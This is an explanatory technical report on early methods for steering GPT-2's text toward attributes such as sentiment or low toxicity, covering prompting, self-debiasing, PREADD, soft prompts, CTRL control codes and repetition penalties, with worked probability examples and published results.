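# Prompts, control codes and attribute models: the baseline methods for controlling GPT-2's text, and how they compare

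## What it means to control GPT-2, and where a method can act

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 and released it in stages, smallest version first. Controlled text generation is the task of making such a model write with a chosen property, or attribute, such as a topic, a positive tone or the absence of abuse. Much of the early work used GPT-2, whose weights anyone can download. Hugging Face's page for the smallest version, *GPT-2*, still lists about ten million downloads a month.

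### How GPT-2 produces text

GPT-2 works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary has 50,257 of them, and it can take in at most 1,024 at a time. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced the model, write the probability of a whole text $x$ as a product of next-token probabilities:

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

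At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose that after "The chicken" only three tokens were possible, "was" with a logit of 2, "is" with 1 and "coop" with 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A sampler draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and then the process repeats.

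Two settings change how the next token is drawn. Temperature divides the logits before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "was" rises to 0.87 and that of "coop" falls to 0.02, while higher temperatures bring the three probabilities closer together. Top-k sampling discards all but the $k$ most likely tokens, so with $k=2$ "coop" can never appear. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the PPLM baseline, used $k=10$ for its own method, $k=5$ for one rival, and almost greedy decoding for another, which nearly always picks the most likely token. Some of the differences in fluency between those methods may come from these sampling choices.

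GPT-2 comes in four sizes. The parameter counts in the original paper were wrong, as OpenAI later acknowledged, so the same models appear in the literature under two sets of names.

| Size in the paper | Corrected size | Layers | Numbers per activation vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117M | 124M | 12 | 768 |
| 345M | 355M | 24 | 1,024 |
| 762M | 774M | 36 | 1,280 |
| 1,542M | 1,558M | 48 | 1,600 |

All four learned from WebText, a collection of slightly over 8 million documents (40 GB of text). Radford and colleagues built it by following outbound links from Reddit that had earned at least 3 "karma", the site's measure of user approval. They left out Wikipedia. No human labelled any of the text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes the training objective as predicting the next word.

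That makes GPT-2 a base model, meaning that nothing in its training rewarded it for following instructions. If you type "Write something positive about chicken", it will likely continue with whatever tends to follow such a sentence on the web, perhaps the next item in a list of writing exercises. Modern chat assistants have had further training that makes them likely to carry out the request instead. But GPT-2 does tend strongly to match the style and content of the text before it, which OpenAI called "chameleon-like". So even when an instruction fails, a cue that usually precedes the kind of text you want can work. When Radford and colleagues put "TL;DR:" after a news article, GPT-2 produced something like a summary, because that string often comes before one on the web. The summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article.

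OpenAI got a reasonable sample only about half the time, even on topics that the training data covers heavily, such as Brexit. The failures it reported include repetition and unnatural changes of topic.

### The request as a conditional probability

GPT-2 supplies $p(x)$, the probability of a text. The user wants $p(x \mid a)$, the probability of a text given that it has attribute $a$. Bayes' rule connects the two:

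$$p(x \mid a)=\frac{p(x)\,p(a \mid x)}{p(a)}\;\propto\;p(x)\,p(a \mid x)$$

The denominator is the same for every text, so it can be ignored when comparing texts. The new term, $p(a \mid x)$, is an attribute model, such as a sentiment classifier, which scores how well a text shows the attribute.

Take the prefix "The chicken" and a request for a positive tone, and pretend that only three continuations exist. The numbers are invented.

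| Continuation | $p(x)$ | $p(a \mid x)$ | Product | $p(x \mid a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is out on the grill" | 0.900 | 0.05 | 0.0450 | 0.33 |
| "was delicious" | 0.099 | 0.90 | 0.0891 | 0.66 |
| "wonderful wonderful wonderful" | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.0010 | 0.01 |

The attribute model alone would select the third line, while GPT-2 alone would nearly always select the first. Multiplying their probabilities favours the second, which is the one a person would want.

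Nobody can fill in such a table for real text, because there are about $10^{94}$ possible sequences of 20 tokens. Moreover, the attribute belongs to the finished passage, but the model generates text one token at a time. Practical methods therefore approximate $p(x \mid a)$ or try to learn it directly from labelled examples.

### Four places to act

When Dathathri and colleagues sampled from unmodified GPT-2 with the prefix "The chicken", the text put the chicken on the grill and then wandered off to a proposed development in Portland's West End. To get a positive passage instead, something in the computation has to change. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, describe a language model as a chain of functions, one for each layer, applied to the text so far:

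$$P(\text{next token} \mid s)=f_T\circ f_{T-1}\circ\cdots\circ f_1(s)$$

A method can change the input $s$, the functions $f$, the vectors passed from one function to the next, or the output probabilities.

Changing the input is the least demanding option, since it requires no training and no access beyond sending text in and reading text out. For example, putting "Five stars! Best dinner in town." before "The chicken" should make words of praise more likely, because the passage now resembles a restaurant review. The difficulty is finding wording that works, and Cheng and Amo Alonso note that success can be sensitive to the choice of prompt. The added text also uses part of the 1,024-token window.

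A second option is to change the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Further training on favourable reviews would make "delicious" more likely after "The chicken" without any added text. The developer needs the full weights, suitable examples, and hardware that can train the model. Ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-2 medium, the second-smallest size, adjusts all 355 million parameters. Each new attribute requires another training run, unless the developer chooses a list of attributes beforehand and trains the model on all of them at once. CTRL, a separate model with 1.6 billion parameters, was trained this way with around 50 control codes. After training, generating text takes no more computation than before.

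The third place is the activations, the vectors that the model computes as it processes text. These include a key and a value for each token at every layer. When GPT-2 predicts what follows "The chicken was", each layer compares the current position with the stored keys for "The" and "chicken" to decide how much weight each gets, then mixes their values in those proportions. The keys and values are stored in the key-value cache so the model doesn't have to recompute the whole text at every step. In GPT-2 medium, the cache holds 49,152 numbers per token (24 layers, each with a key and a value of 1,024 numbers).

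Dathathri and colleagues point out that the past affects future predictions only through this cache. A method can therefore keep the words "The chicken" but change the numbers stored for them, and get a different continuation. PPLM does this with gradients from an attribute model; other methods add a precomputed vector to the activations of certain layers. Both approaches require access to the model's internals while it runs, and gradient methods also need a backward pass, which computes how each stored number affects the score. The language model needs no training, but the attribute model may need a little. PPLM's classifiers have about a thousand trainable parameters per attribute, and its word lists have none.

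Finally, a method can let GPT-2 finish its computation and then change the probabilities. Suppose that after "The chicken was" the model gives "raw" a probability of 0.10 and "delicious" 0.05, and a scorer puts the chance of a positive passage at 0.1 with "raw" and 0.9 with "delicious". Multiplying gives 0.010 and 0.045, so "delicious" becomes more likely than "raw". This is Bayes' rule applied one token at a time. It requires the probabilities of the candidate tokens at every step, but not the weights or activations. It also requires a scorer that can score unfinished sentences, which someone usually has to train. Running the scorer at every step can slow generation considerably. A simpler approach is to generate several complete passages and keep the one that scores best, and a user can add that step to any of the other methods.

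This way of sorting methods has held up reasonably well. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the links between language models and control theory, uses the headings input optimisation, parameter editing and activation-level interventions. These correspond to the first three places.

The places where a method can act overlap. A prompt also works through the cache, because later tokens draw on the keys and values that "Five stars!" leaves there. But a prompt can produce only internal states that come from some actual text, whereas a direct edit can set the activations to anything, including states that no text produces. Activation methods can therefore change more, and plausibly can damage the prose in more ways.

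### Why control and fluency belong together

A method can score well on control effectiveness, the share of outputs judged to show the attribute, and still be useless. If it answered every request for positive text with "wonderful wonderful wonderful wonderful", a sentiment classifier would probably give it a score near 100%. Dathathri and colleagues found a milder form of this problem when they pushed GPT-2's activations towards the attribute and did nothing else. The text quickly degenerated into unrealistic passages that satisfied the classifier. In the Bayes formula, this amounts to keeping $p(a \mid x)$ but dropping $p(x)$.

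Researchers use two automatic measures to catch this. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a scoring language model:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

If a text has two tokens and the scoring model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Text with lower perplexity is usually considered more fluent. Researchers also compare language models by their perplexity on a fixed set of human-written text. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Radford and colleagues report 37.50 for the smallest GPT-2 and 17.48 for the largest.

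Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a measure of fluency. It depends on which model does the scoring. Dathathri and colleagues used GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, while Cheng and Amo Alonso used a much later model, Qwen-2.5-3B, so perplexities from the two papers are not comparable. Repetitive text can also score well, because after "wonderful" has appeared several times in a row, another "wonderful" is easy to predict. And perplexity can stay almost the same when readers notice that the text has become less fluent. When Dathathri and colleagues steered GPT-2 towards a requested sentiment, taking a single sample each time, human judges found the right sentiment in 39.6% of passages, up from 19.3%. Perplexity hardly changed (42.1 before, 41.8 after), but the judges' fluency rating fell from 3.54 to 2.79 on a scale from 1 to 5.

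Dist-n measures repetition by dividing the number of distinct $n$-word sequences by the total number. "The chicken was wonderful" has four different words out of four, so its Dist-1 is 1. "Wonderful" written four times has a Dist-1 of 1/4 and, since all three word pairs are identical, a Dist-2 of 1/3. The score tends to fall as the amount of text grows, because common words recur, so comparisons are fair only between samples of similar size. Dathathri and colleagues had fewer samples from CTRL than from their own method, and they warn that this raised CTRL's scores.

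Most of these methods also have an adjustable control strength, and raising it tends to produce more of the attribute but worse text. A single effectiveness figure therefore applies to only one setting, and it is not very informative without a measure of fluency. Two methods can be compared when their fluency is about equal, or when their papers report both measures across a range of settings.

### Steering and control

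Cheng and Amo Alonso distinguish steering from control, which the literature often conflates. They define steering as biasing a model's internal representations or outputs towards a desired result without guaranteeing it. Control, in their usage, enforces a constraint, such as a probability of positive sentiment above 0.75, with a formal guarantee that the constraint holds. The methods in this report fall short of control in that sense.

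By that standard, the GPT-2 baselines all steer. Prompting and fine-tuning make praise more likely. PPLM takes a fixed number of gradient steps per token, typically three to ten, which doesn't ensure that the passage ends up positive. Reweighting lowers the probability of "raw", but the token can still be sampled if its probability is above zero. Setting a token's probability to zero guarantees that it never appears. However, GPT-2 can often spell the same word with smaller tokens, and tone depends on more than which words appear.

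Cheng and Amo Alonso's own method does guarantee that the activations stay inside a region that a trained classifier marks as acceptable. That guarantee would extend to the finished text only if the classifier were right at every point the activations can reach, which Cheng and Amo Alonso concede is rarely true in practice. The older terms "control code" and "control strength" are still standard, although both refer to steering.

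## Prompt conditioning: control through the input text

Prompt conditioning controls the output only through the text that comes before it. If $r$ is an added prefix and $x_{1:i}$ is the text so far, GPT-2 draws the next token from $p(x_{i+1}\mid r,x_{1:i})$ instead of $p(x_{i+1}\mid x_{1:i})$. The weights and the sampling method don't change.

### A prompt as evidence about the document

To predict the next word of a web page, it helps a lot to know what kind of page it is, since "delicious" is common in restaurant reviews and rare in tax guidance. An ideal predictor of web text would consider every kind of document $k$, weighted by how likely it is given the prefix:

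$$p(w\mid r)=\sum_k p(k\mid r)\,p(w\mid k,r)$$

GPT-2 has no explicit list of document types and only approximates this ideal, but the formula helps explain why some prompts work and others don't.

On the web, the sentence "Write a positive review of the restaurant." probably appears more often in homework sheets than directly above a review. Suppose a review follows it 10% of the time, that such a review contains praise 90% of the time, and that other pages contain praise 5% of the time. The chance of praise is then 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05, or about 0.14. If the prefix is instead "Five stars! Best dinner in town." and 95% of pages that start this way are reviews, the same calculation gives 0.86. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real difference between an instruction that only describes the desired text and a prefix that begins it.

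### How well task prompts worked

Radford and colleagues expected WebText to contain incidental demonstrations of many tasks. On one page, for example, a speaker complains about the word "perfume" and gives the French word as an improvement. The researchers tested the largest GPT-2 by arranging the input so that the answer would be the natural continuation.

| Task | Cue | GPT-2's score | For comparison |
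|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | "TL;DR:" after the article | 21.4 (ROUGE) | 15.0 without the cue; 21.0 for three random sentences |
| French to English | Example pairs joined by "=" | 11.5 (BLEU) | 33.5 for the best unsupervised system |
| English to French | The same | 5 (BLEU) | Slightly better for word-by-word substitution |
| Questions about a document | "A:" after the document and conversation | 55 (F1) | 89 for humans |
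| Factual questions | Example questions with answers | 4.1% correct | 30–50% for systems that look up documents |

ROUGE, BLEU and F1 all measure overlap with reference answers, and higher is better. The summarisation test is the most informative about prompting, because it includes a run without the cue. Adding the six-character cue raised the score by 6.4 points, so it clearly changed what GPT-2 did. The translation scores are surprising because Radford and colleagues had tried to remove non-English pages, and a language detector found only 10 MB of French in the 40 GB of training text.

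These are tasks rather than attributes. For attributes, *Plug and Play with Prompts* (Ajwani, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested two kinds of prompt on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). A zero-shot prompt told the model to complete a sentence in a given style, and a five-shot prompt put five examples of the style before the sentence. An external classifier judged the completions. On two sentiment tasks, zero-shot prompts produced the right style in 43% and 54% of cases, and five-shot prompts in 52% and 71%. On formality and toxicity, zero-shot prompts succeeded in about 30% of cases and five-shot prompts in 36–39%. The test sets were small (64 openings for each task close to the classifier's training data), so differences of a few points mean little. Still, examples worked better than instructions on all four tasks, as you'd expect if GPT-2 treats a prompt as evidence about the document.

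### Where prompts fall short

A prompt has no setting for how strongly it controls the text. You can write "very positive" instead of "positive", or paste in three reviews instead of one, but you can't tell beforehand how much difference this will make. In *PREADD*, Pei, Yang and Klein (2023) give this as a main reason for looking beyond prompting, because when a prompt fails, it is unclear how to strengthen its effect.

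The influence of a prompt can also fade. GPT-2 bases each prediction on the text it has already generated as well as the prompt, so if a review wanders from the food to the parking, the next prediction depends partly on the parking. Once the text exceeds the 1,024-token window, some of it must be dropped, usually the oldest part, which includes the prompt. The evidence for fading within the window is indirect. Radford and colleagues noticed that GPT-2's summaries often focused on recent content from the article, which suggests that nearby text has more influence. But this observation about articles doesn't show how quickly a request for a positive tone loses its effect.

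A prompt's wording also matters, and its effects are sometimes hard to predict. In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) asked models whether a passage contained something such as a threat, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. Removing the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" from this prompt severely reduced accuracy for almost all the models, while replacing other words made little difference. The smaller models did no better than chance when the prompt asked about "toxic language" without defining it. These prompts were for classifying text, so the results are only weak evidence about prompts for generating it.

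Prompt conditioning works worst with negative instructions. Schick and colleagues consider the prefix "The following text is not racist:". People write this above text that a reader might take for racist, so the prefix makes racism a more likely subject. The language models of the time also handled negation poorly in general.

Pei and colleagues measured the effect on OPT-6.7B, a later base model from Meta with 6.7 billion parameters, rather than on GPT-2. They put a sentence before each opening stating that the text "does not perpetuate negative stereotypes", is not threatening or sexually explicit, and contains no profanity. On 1,000 highly toxic openings, the average toxicity of the continuations rose from 0.375 to 0.441. It also rose on GPT-J, another base model, from 0.301 to 0.332. The scores come from Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit.

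These prompts don't always backfire, though. Pei and colleagues also tested the prefix "The following text does not exhibit gender stereotypes." They cut off sentences about people in 40 occupations just before a pronoun, and defined bias as the distance between 0.5 and the probability of a female pronoun. The prefix raised the average bias of OPT from 0.201 to 0.254 but lowered that of GPT-J from 0.252 to 0.219. OPT's increase looks more like a general shift towards "he" than a strengthening of stereotypes, because the prefix made female pronouns less likely for 35 of the 40 occupations, including nurse and hairdresser. The shift counts as added bias because OPT already favoured "he" for most of the occupations.

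### Self-debiasing

If GPT-2 responds to the mention of an attribute and largely misses the "not", one solution is to ask for the bad attribute and then do the opposite. Schick and colleagues call their version self-debiasing. At each step, GPT-2 runs once on the ordinary text $x$ and once on the same text after a prefix such as "The following text contains a threat:". For each candidate word $w$, the method then computes the difference in probability:

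$$\Delta(w)=p(w\mid x)-p(w\mid \text{prefix},x)$$

A negative $\Delta(w)$ means that the bad prefix made the word $w$ more likely. The method multiplies the ordinary probability of each such word by $e^{\lambda\Delta(w)}$, which is less than 1, and leaves the other words' probabilities unchanged. It then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the control strength.

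Suppose the text so far is "You are a", and the prefix describes the text as rude. Without the prefix, "friend" has a probability of 0.30 and "idiot" 0.10. With the prefix, the two probabilities swap. For "friend", $\Delta$ is +0.20, so its multiplier is 1. For "idiot", $\Delta$ is −0.20, and with $\lambda=10$ the multiplier is $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. "Friend" was three times as likely as "idiot" and is now about 22 times as likely. With $\lambda=100$ the multiplier for "idiot" would be almost zero, but Schick and colleagues set a minimum of 0.01, so "friend" becomes only 300 times as likely.

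Self-debiasing changes the text less than a direct instruction would. The prefix "The following text is not racist:" can shift the probability of every word, whereas self-debiasing keeps the relative probabilities of the words it doesn't penalise. It can also handle several attributes at once by running one prefix for each and using the lowest $\Delta$.

Schick and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 XL, the largest version, with 1,225 openings that language models tend to continue in very toxic ways. They suppressed six attributes at once, including threats, profanity and attacks on identity, and counted a continuation as showing an attribute if Perspective API gave that attribute a probability of at least 50%. The perplexities below are for WikiText-2, a fixed set of Wikipedia text.

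| Setting | Continuations with an attribute, average of six | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL alone | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| $\lambda=10$ | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| $\lambda=50$ | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| $\lambda=100$ | 17.6% | 21.4 |
| $\lambda=100$, keywords only | 22.3% | 19.5 |

In the last row, single words such as "rude" and "violent" replaced the full descriptions. They did worse on both measures than the descriptions did at $\lambda=50$, so wording affects generation as well as classification. Banning a list of 403 words reduced the average to 27.2%, about as good as $\lambda=10$, but it also blocks those words where they are harmless.

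Crowdworkers confirmed the improvement on 100 of the openings. With $\lambda=100$, the average share of continuations they judged to show an attribute fell from 25.2% to 12.7%. They found far fewer problems than Perspective API did in the same texts, but the relative reduction was similar. They also rated the new continuations slightly more fluent (87.0% against 83.3%), even though perplexity on Wikipedia text was higher.

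Self-debiasing depends on GPT-2 having learned what the attribute looks like. When Schick and colleagues had GPT-2 models of different sizes classify text, GPT-2 XL's answers matched Perspective API's 72.7% of the time on average, but the smallest model did no better than chance. The method may therefore do little for small models. If a model has learned an attribute, extending the method to it only takes a new description. *Diagnosing and Debiasing Corpus-Based Political Bias and Insults in GPT2* (2023) applied the method to political bias in this way.

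Self-debiasing sometimes fails on GPT-2 XL as well. One prompt, about a police report, quoted someone's angry words and ended mid-sentence. GPT-2 XL continued it with a death threat, repeated three times, and self-debiasing with $\lambda=10$ produced exactly the same continuation. The method also penalises many harmless words, and each extra attribute requires another run of the model at every generation step.

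### PREADD: a prompt with a strength setting

Self-debiasing can only suppress. Pei and colleagues designed PREADD, short for Prefix-Adaptive Decoding, to push in either direction. It also runs the model with and without a prefix, but it compares log-probabilities. Let $p_0(w)$ be the probability of token $w$ without the prefix, and $p_r(w)$ its probability with the prefix. PREADD then computes:

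$$d=\log p_r(w)-\log p_0(w)$$

PREADD adds $\alpha d$ to the ordinary log-probability of each token. After rescaling, this gives:

$$p_{\text{new}}(w)\;\propto\;p_r(w)^{\alpha}\;p_0(w)^{1-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=0$ the prompt has no effect, and $\alpha=1$ is ordinary prompting. Values above 1 exaggerate the prompt's effect, and negative values reverse it.

Suppose the next word after "The chicken was" can only be "raw" or "delicious", with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Adding a prefix that describes the text as very positive changes these probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8. Then $d$ is $\log(0.2/0.6)=-1.10$ for "raw" and $\log(0.8/0.4)=0.69$ for "delicious".

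| $\alpha$ | "raw" before rescaling | "delicious" before rescaling | Final probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.6² / 0.2 = 1.8 | 0.4² / 0.8 = 0.2 | 0.90 and 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.20 and 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.2² / 0.6 = 0.067 | 0.8² / 0.4 = 1.6 | 0.04 and 0.96 |

The prefix multiplies the odds of "delicious" over "raw" by six, and each further unit of $\alpha$ multiplies them by six again. By Bayes' rule, $d$ measures how strongly a token indicates the attribute that the prefix describes, so it serves as an attribute model that needs no separate training.

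Using logarithms makes a big difference for rare words. If a bad prefix raises the probability of a slur from 0.0001 to 0.001, $\Delta$ is only −0.0009, and self-debiasing with $\lambda=100$ reduces the slur's probability by about 9%. PREADD with $\alpha=-1$ divides it by ten, before rescaling. But the same arithmetic can also amplify chance differences among thousands of unlikely tokens. Pei and colleagues report that text tends to degenerate when $\alpha$ is above about 2.5 or below about −2.5, because nonsensical tokens become too likely.

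The toxicity and gender bias experiments used prefixes describing the unwanted attribute, with $\alpha=-1$. All of these results are for OPT-6.7B, not GPT-2.

| Method | Toxicity, random openings | Toxicity, toxic openings | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B alone | 0.152 | 0.375 | 0.201 |
| Negative prompt | 0.200 | 0.441 | 0.254 |
| PREADD | 0.134 | 0.299 | 0.157 |

PREADD did better than the negative prompt on every measure, using almost the same sentence without the "not". People judged 400 continuations of the toxic openings per method, and the share they rated toxic fell from 56% to 44%, with no significant change in fluency or relevance. As before, part of the improvement in the gender result seems to be a general shift towards "she". PREADD made female pronouns more likely for 33 of the 40 occupations, including some where they were already more likely than not, such as hairdresser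 (from 0.70 to 0.75).

For sentiment, the model had to continue the start of a positive film review in a negative way, or the reverse. OPT alone succeeded in 17% and 14% of cases respectively, a plain prompt in 31% and 37%, and PREADD with $\alpha=2$ in 63% and 62%. Perplexity rose from about 50 to 68. Pei and colleagues also varied the strength setting $\alpha$ on the positive openings. Success peaked at $\alpha=2$ and fell to 47% at $\alpha=3$, where perplexity was 88. At $\alpha=5$, perplexity reached 194.

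PREADD with $\alpha=1$ should be identical to the plain prompt, yet on the positive openings it succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 31% for the prompt. Chance is an unlikely explanation with 1,000 openings, so something else presumably differed between the two runs. The true advantage of $\alpha=2$ over plain prompting may therefore be nearer 22 points than 32.

### Soft prompts

Self-debiasing and PREADD keep the prompt in ordinary words and change how the model uses it. Soft prompts use trained vectors instead of words. GPT-2 converts every token into a vector before processing it, and the later computation also works on vectors that don't match any real token. A developer can therefore put a few extra vectors before the text and train them by gradient descent while keeping the model's own weights frozen.

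In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) go further and learn vectors for every layer. *Few-Shot Table-to-Text Generation with Prefix-Controlled Generator* (2022) describes these vectors as additional key-value pairs, so they affect later tokens just as a real prompt's cached keys and values do. The learned numbers total about 0.1% of GPT-2's parameter count, or roughly 355,000 in GPT-2 medium, which is enough to fill the cache for about seven imaginary tokens.

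Li and Liang tested the method on table-to-text generation, the task of turning structured data into sentences. On three datasets, it performed about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. It also beat adapters, small trainable layers added to the network, by an average of 4.1 BLEU points when both methods had the same number of trainable parameters. This is strong evidence that a short prefix with the right values can redirect GPT-2. But the task has reference answers to learn from, and success at it doesn't guarantee control over tone.

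Ajwani and colleagues trained soft prompts for tone and style, with vectors at the input only. GPT-2 Large completed an opening, a classifier scored the completion, and gradients from the classifier adjusted the prompt, so training needed no reference texts. Sampling a token blocks gradients, so during training they replaced each chosen token with a weighted average of token vectors that was very close to a single token's vector. Training on the classifier's score alone soon produced prompts that led to incoherent text with good scores. They therefore added a term to the objective that penalised next-token probabilities that strayed too far from those of GPT-2 without the prompt.

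480 training openings were enough for tasks close to the classifier's own data. The best version of the method reached 93% and 92% on the two sentiment tasks, compared with 52% and 71% for five-shot prompting, and also had lower perplexity. Another version that the paper highlights reached only 61% and 57%, which is worse than five-shot prompting on the second task. The advantage of soft prompts over ordinary ones evidently depends a good deal on the details of the method.

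A soft prompt has to be trained separately for each attribute, with access to the model's gradients. Training fixes the balance between style and fluency, so the user still can't adjust the strength of the control at generation time. A soft prompt trained for GPT-2 Medium also won't fit GPT-2 Large, whose vectors are longer. Soft prompts are harder to interpret than a text prompt like "Five stars! Best dinner in town.", whose effect anyone can guess, because they are lists of numbers that need not correspond to any words. The only practical way to find out what a soft prompt does is to generate text with it.

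## Control learned in training: control codes and fine-tuning

Soft prompts leave GPT-2's weights frozen. A developer can instead train the whole model, either from scratch on labeled text or by fine-tuning a pretrained model.

### How CTRL learns its codes

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model on labelled text from the start. The model, built at Salesforce Research, also differs from GPT-2 in several ways unrelated to control.

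| | CTRL | Largest GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1,630M | 1,558M |
| Layers | 48 | 48 |
| Numbers per activation vector | 1,280 | 1,600 |
| Vocabulary | About 250,000 tokens | 50,257 tokens |
| Longest training sequence | 256 or 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Training text | 140 GB, with Wikipedia | 40 GB, without Wikipedia |

Differences in training data or vocabulary may explain some of the performance gap between CTRL and a method built on GPT-2.

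The training text came from named sources, such as Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg, Amazon reviews, news sites and 45 subreddits. Keskar and colleagues gave each source a control code. Amazon reviews have the code Reviews, Project Gutenberg has Books, and the subreddits r/nosleep and r/legaladvice have Horror and Legal. The researchers then cut the text into sequences, each from a single source, and made the source's code the first token of every sequence, even when many sequences came from the same book.

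From there, training works as it does for GPT-2, except that every prediction also depends on the code $c$:

$$p(x\mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_{<i},c)$$

$$\mathcal{L}(D)=-\sum_{k}\sum_{i}\log p_\theta(x_i^k\mid x_{<i}^k,c^k)$$

Here $x_{<i}$ means the tokens before position $i$, $k$ indexes the training sequences, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Training lowers the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the token that comes next.

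Using the control code lowers the model's loss, though nothing in the formula requires it. Suppose "delicious" follows "The chicken was" 20% of the time in reviews and 2% of the time across all sources. A model that ignored the code would have to predict 2% everywhere, and each "delicious" in a review would add 3.9 to the loss. A model that used the code could predict 20% in reviews, and the same word would add only 1.6. Gradient descent therefore pushes the weights towards using the code. The ideal predictor described earlier has to infer what kind of document it is continuing. A prompt changes the probability of each kind, while a control code largely determines which kind it is.

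### What the codes can request

Given the code Horror and the opening "A knife", CTRL wrote about a knife handle, a scream and a weeping spider. Given the code Reviews and the same opening, it wrote that a knife "is a tool and this one does the job well", and added a rating of 4.0. CTRL can also generate text from a code alone.

Some sources have secondary codes that narrow the request. After Reviews, a user can add "Rating:" and a value from 1.0 to 5.0. In the published samples, 5.0 produced praise for a hair product and 1.0 produced a complaint about a flimsy phone case. For Reddit text, "Title:" and "Text:" determine which part of a post comes first. Only the code that names the source is guaranteed to start every training sequence. Secondary codes appear wherever they occurred in the data, often at the start of a document, so a sequence cut from the middle of a long document may not contain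 them.

Web addresses also work as codes. CTRL's training data includes OpenWebText, an open collection of linked web pages, and Keskar and colleagues put each page's address before its text. A user can then invent an address in the same format. The researchers invented a CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister and changed only the year. CTRL wrote about Bush and Blair for 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018. The 2007 pairing was plausible but wrong, because the address had a September date and Blair had already left office. Changing the site also changes the meaning of the other words in the address. An invented address ending in "star-spotted" produced text about an astronomical discovery when the site was CNN, and about the actress Winona Ryder when it was an entertainment site.

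CTRL can combine codes in ways that did not occur in its training data. Keskar and colleagues put the code Diet, which stands for the subreddit r/keto, before an English sentence about losing ten kilograms and its German translation. CTRL continued with alternating English and German sentences on the same subject. The Translation code on its own gives less coherent sequences, because the translation data consisted of single lines in random order, while posts about diets run over many lines.

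All of this evidence is sample texts. Keskar and colleagues didn't measure how often the generated text matched its control code, so the success rates for CTRL come from later papers that used it as a baseline.

### Penalised sampling

The same paper introduced a way of choosing tokens that has spread much further than CTRL itself. Asked for the capital of Australia, a good model gives Canberra the highest probability but leaves some for Sydney and Melbourne, so random sampling sometimes picks a wrong city. Always taking the most likely token avoids that, but it tends to make the text repeat itself. Keskar and colleagues therefore take the most likely token after lowering the scores of tokens that the model has already generated. If $x_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ the temperature, the probabilities become:

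$$p_i=\frac{\exp\big(x_i/(T\cdot I_i)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(x_j/(T\cdot I_j)\big)}$$

$I_i$ equals the penalty $\theta$ (unrelated to the model's weights) for tokens already generated and 1 for all others. The paper recommends $\theta\approx1.2$.

At a temperature of 1, dividing a repeated token's score of 2.4 by 1.2 gives 2.0, which cuts the token's odds against any new token by about a third. But dividing a score of −2.4 by 1.2 gives −2.0, which is higher, so the odds rise by about half. The formula as printed therefore makes repetition more likely whenever the repeated token's score is negative.

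This rarely did any harm in CTRL, because its scores were very rarely negative. patrickvonplaten, a contributor to Hugging Face's software library, checked the released code and found that it divides the score whatever its sign. Common libraries now divide positive scores and multiply negative ones, so −2.4 becomes −2.88. *MAGA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting machine-generated text, still gives the uncorrected formula.

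The corrected version has a subtler problem. According to *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (2026), a setting of 1.1 to 1.3 does not mean roughly the same thing on every model, although people expect it to. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. But the penalty then lowers the repeated token's score from 12.4 to 10.3, a drop of 2.1 instead of 0.4. Two models with identical predictions can therefore respond quite differently to the same $\theta$. This matters when comparing CTRL with other methods, because a repetition penalty tends to raise Dist-n regardless of what the control code does.

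### Running the codes backwards

Since CTRL gives a probability to any text under any code, it can also estimate which code a text fits best. Keskar and colleagues call this source attribution, and it is another use of Bayes' rule:

$$p(c\mid x)\;\propto\;p(x\mid c)\,p(c)$$

In an invented example with only two codes, Legal and Wikipedia, the text "My landlord kept my deposit." has probability $8\times10^{-12}$ under Legal and $1\times10^{-12}$ under Wikipedia. If both codes are equally likely beforehand, the probability of Legal given the text is 8/9, or 0.89. If the prior $p(c)$ instead follows the amount of training text, and Wikipedia has 20 times as much, the ratio of Legal to Wikipedia becomes 8 to 20, and Wikipedia is the more likely code, with probability 0.71. Keskar and colleagues found that a prior based on the size of each source favoured the large sources too heavily, so they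 made all the source codes equally likely.

Some of the results are sensible. The method attributes the opening of Shakespeare's first sonnet to Project Gutenberg and a sentence about a landlord suing over unpaid rent to r/legaladvice. Other results show that it picks up subject matter more than opinion. For text whose speaker wants to be "a fun aunt" and has no interest in babies, the top source is r/babybumps, a pregnancy forum, ahead of r/childfree.

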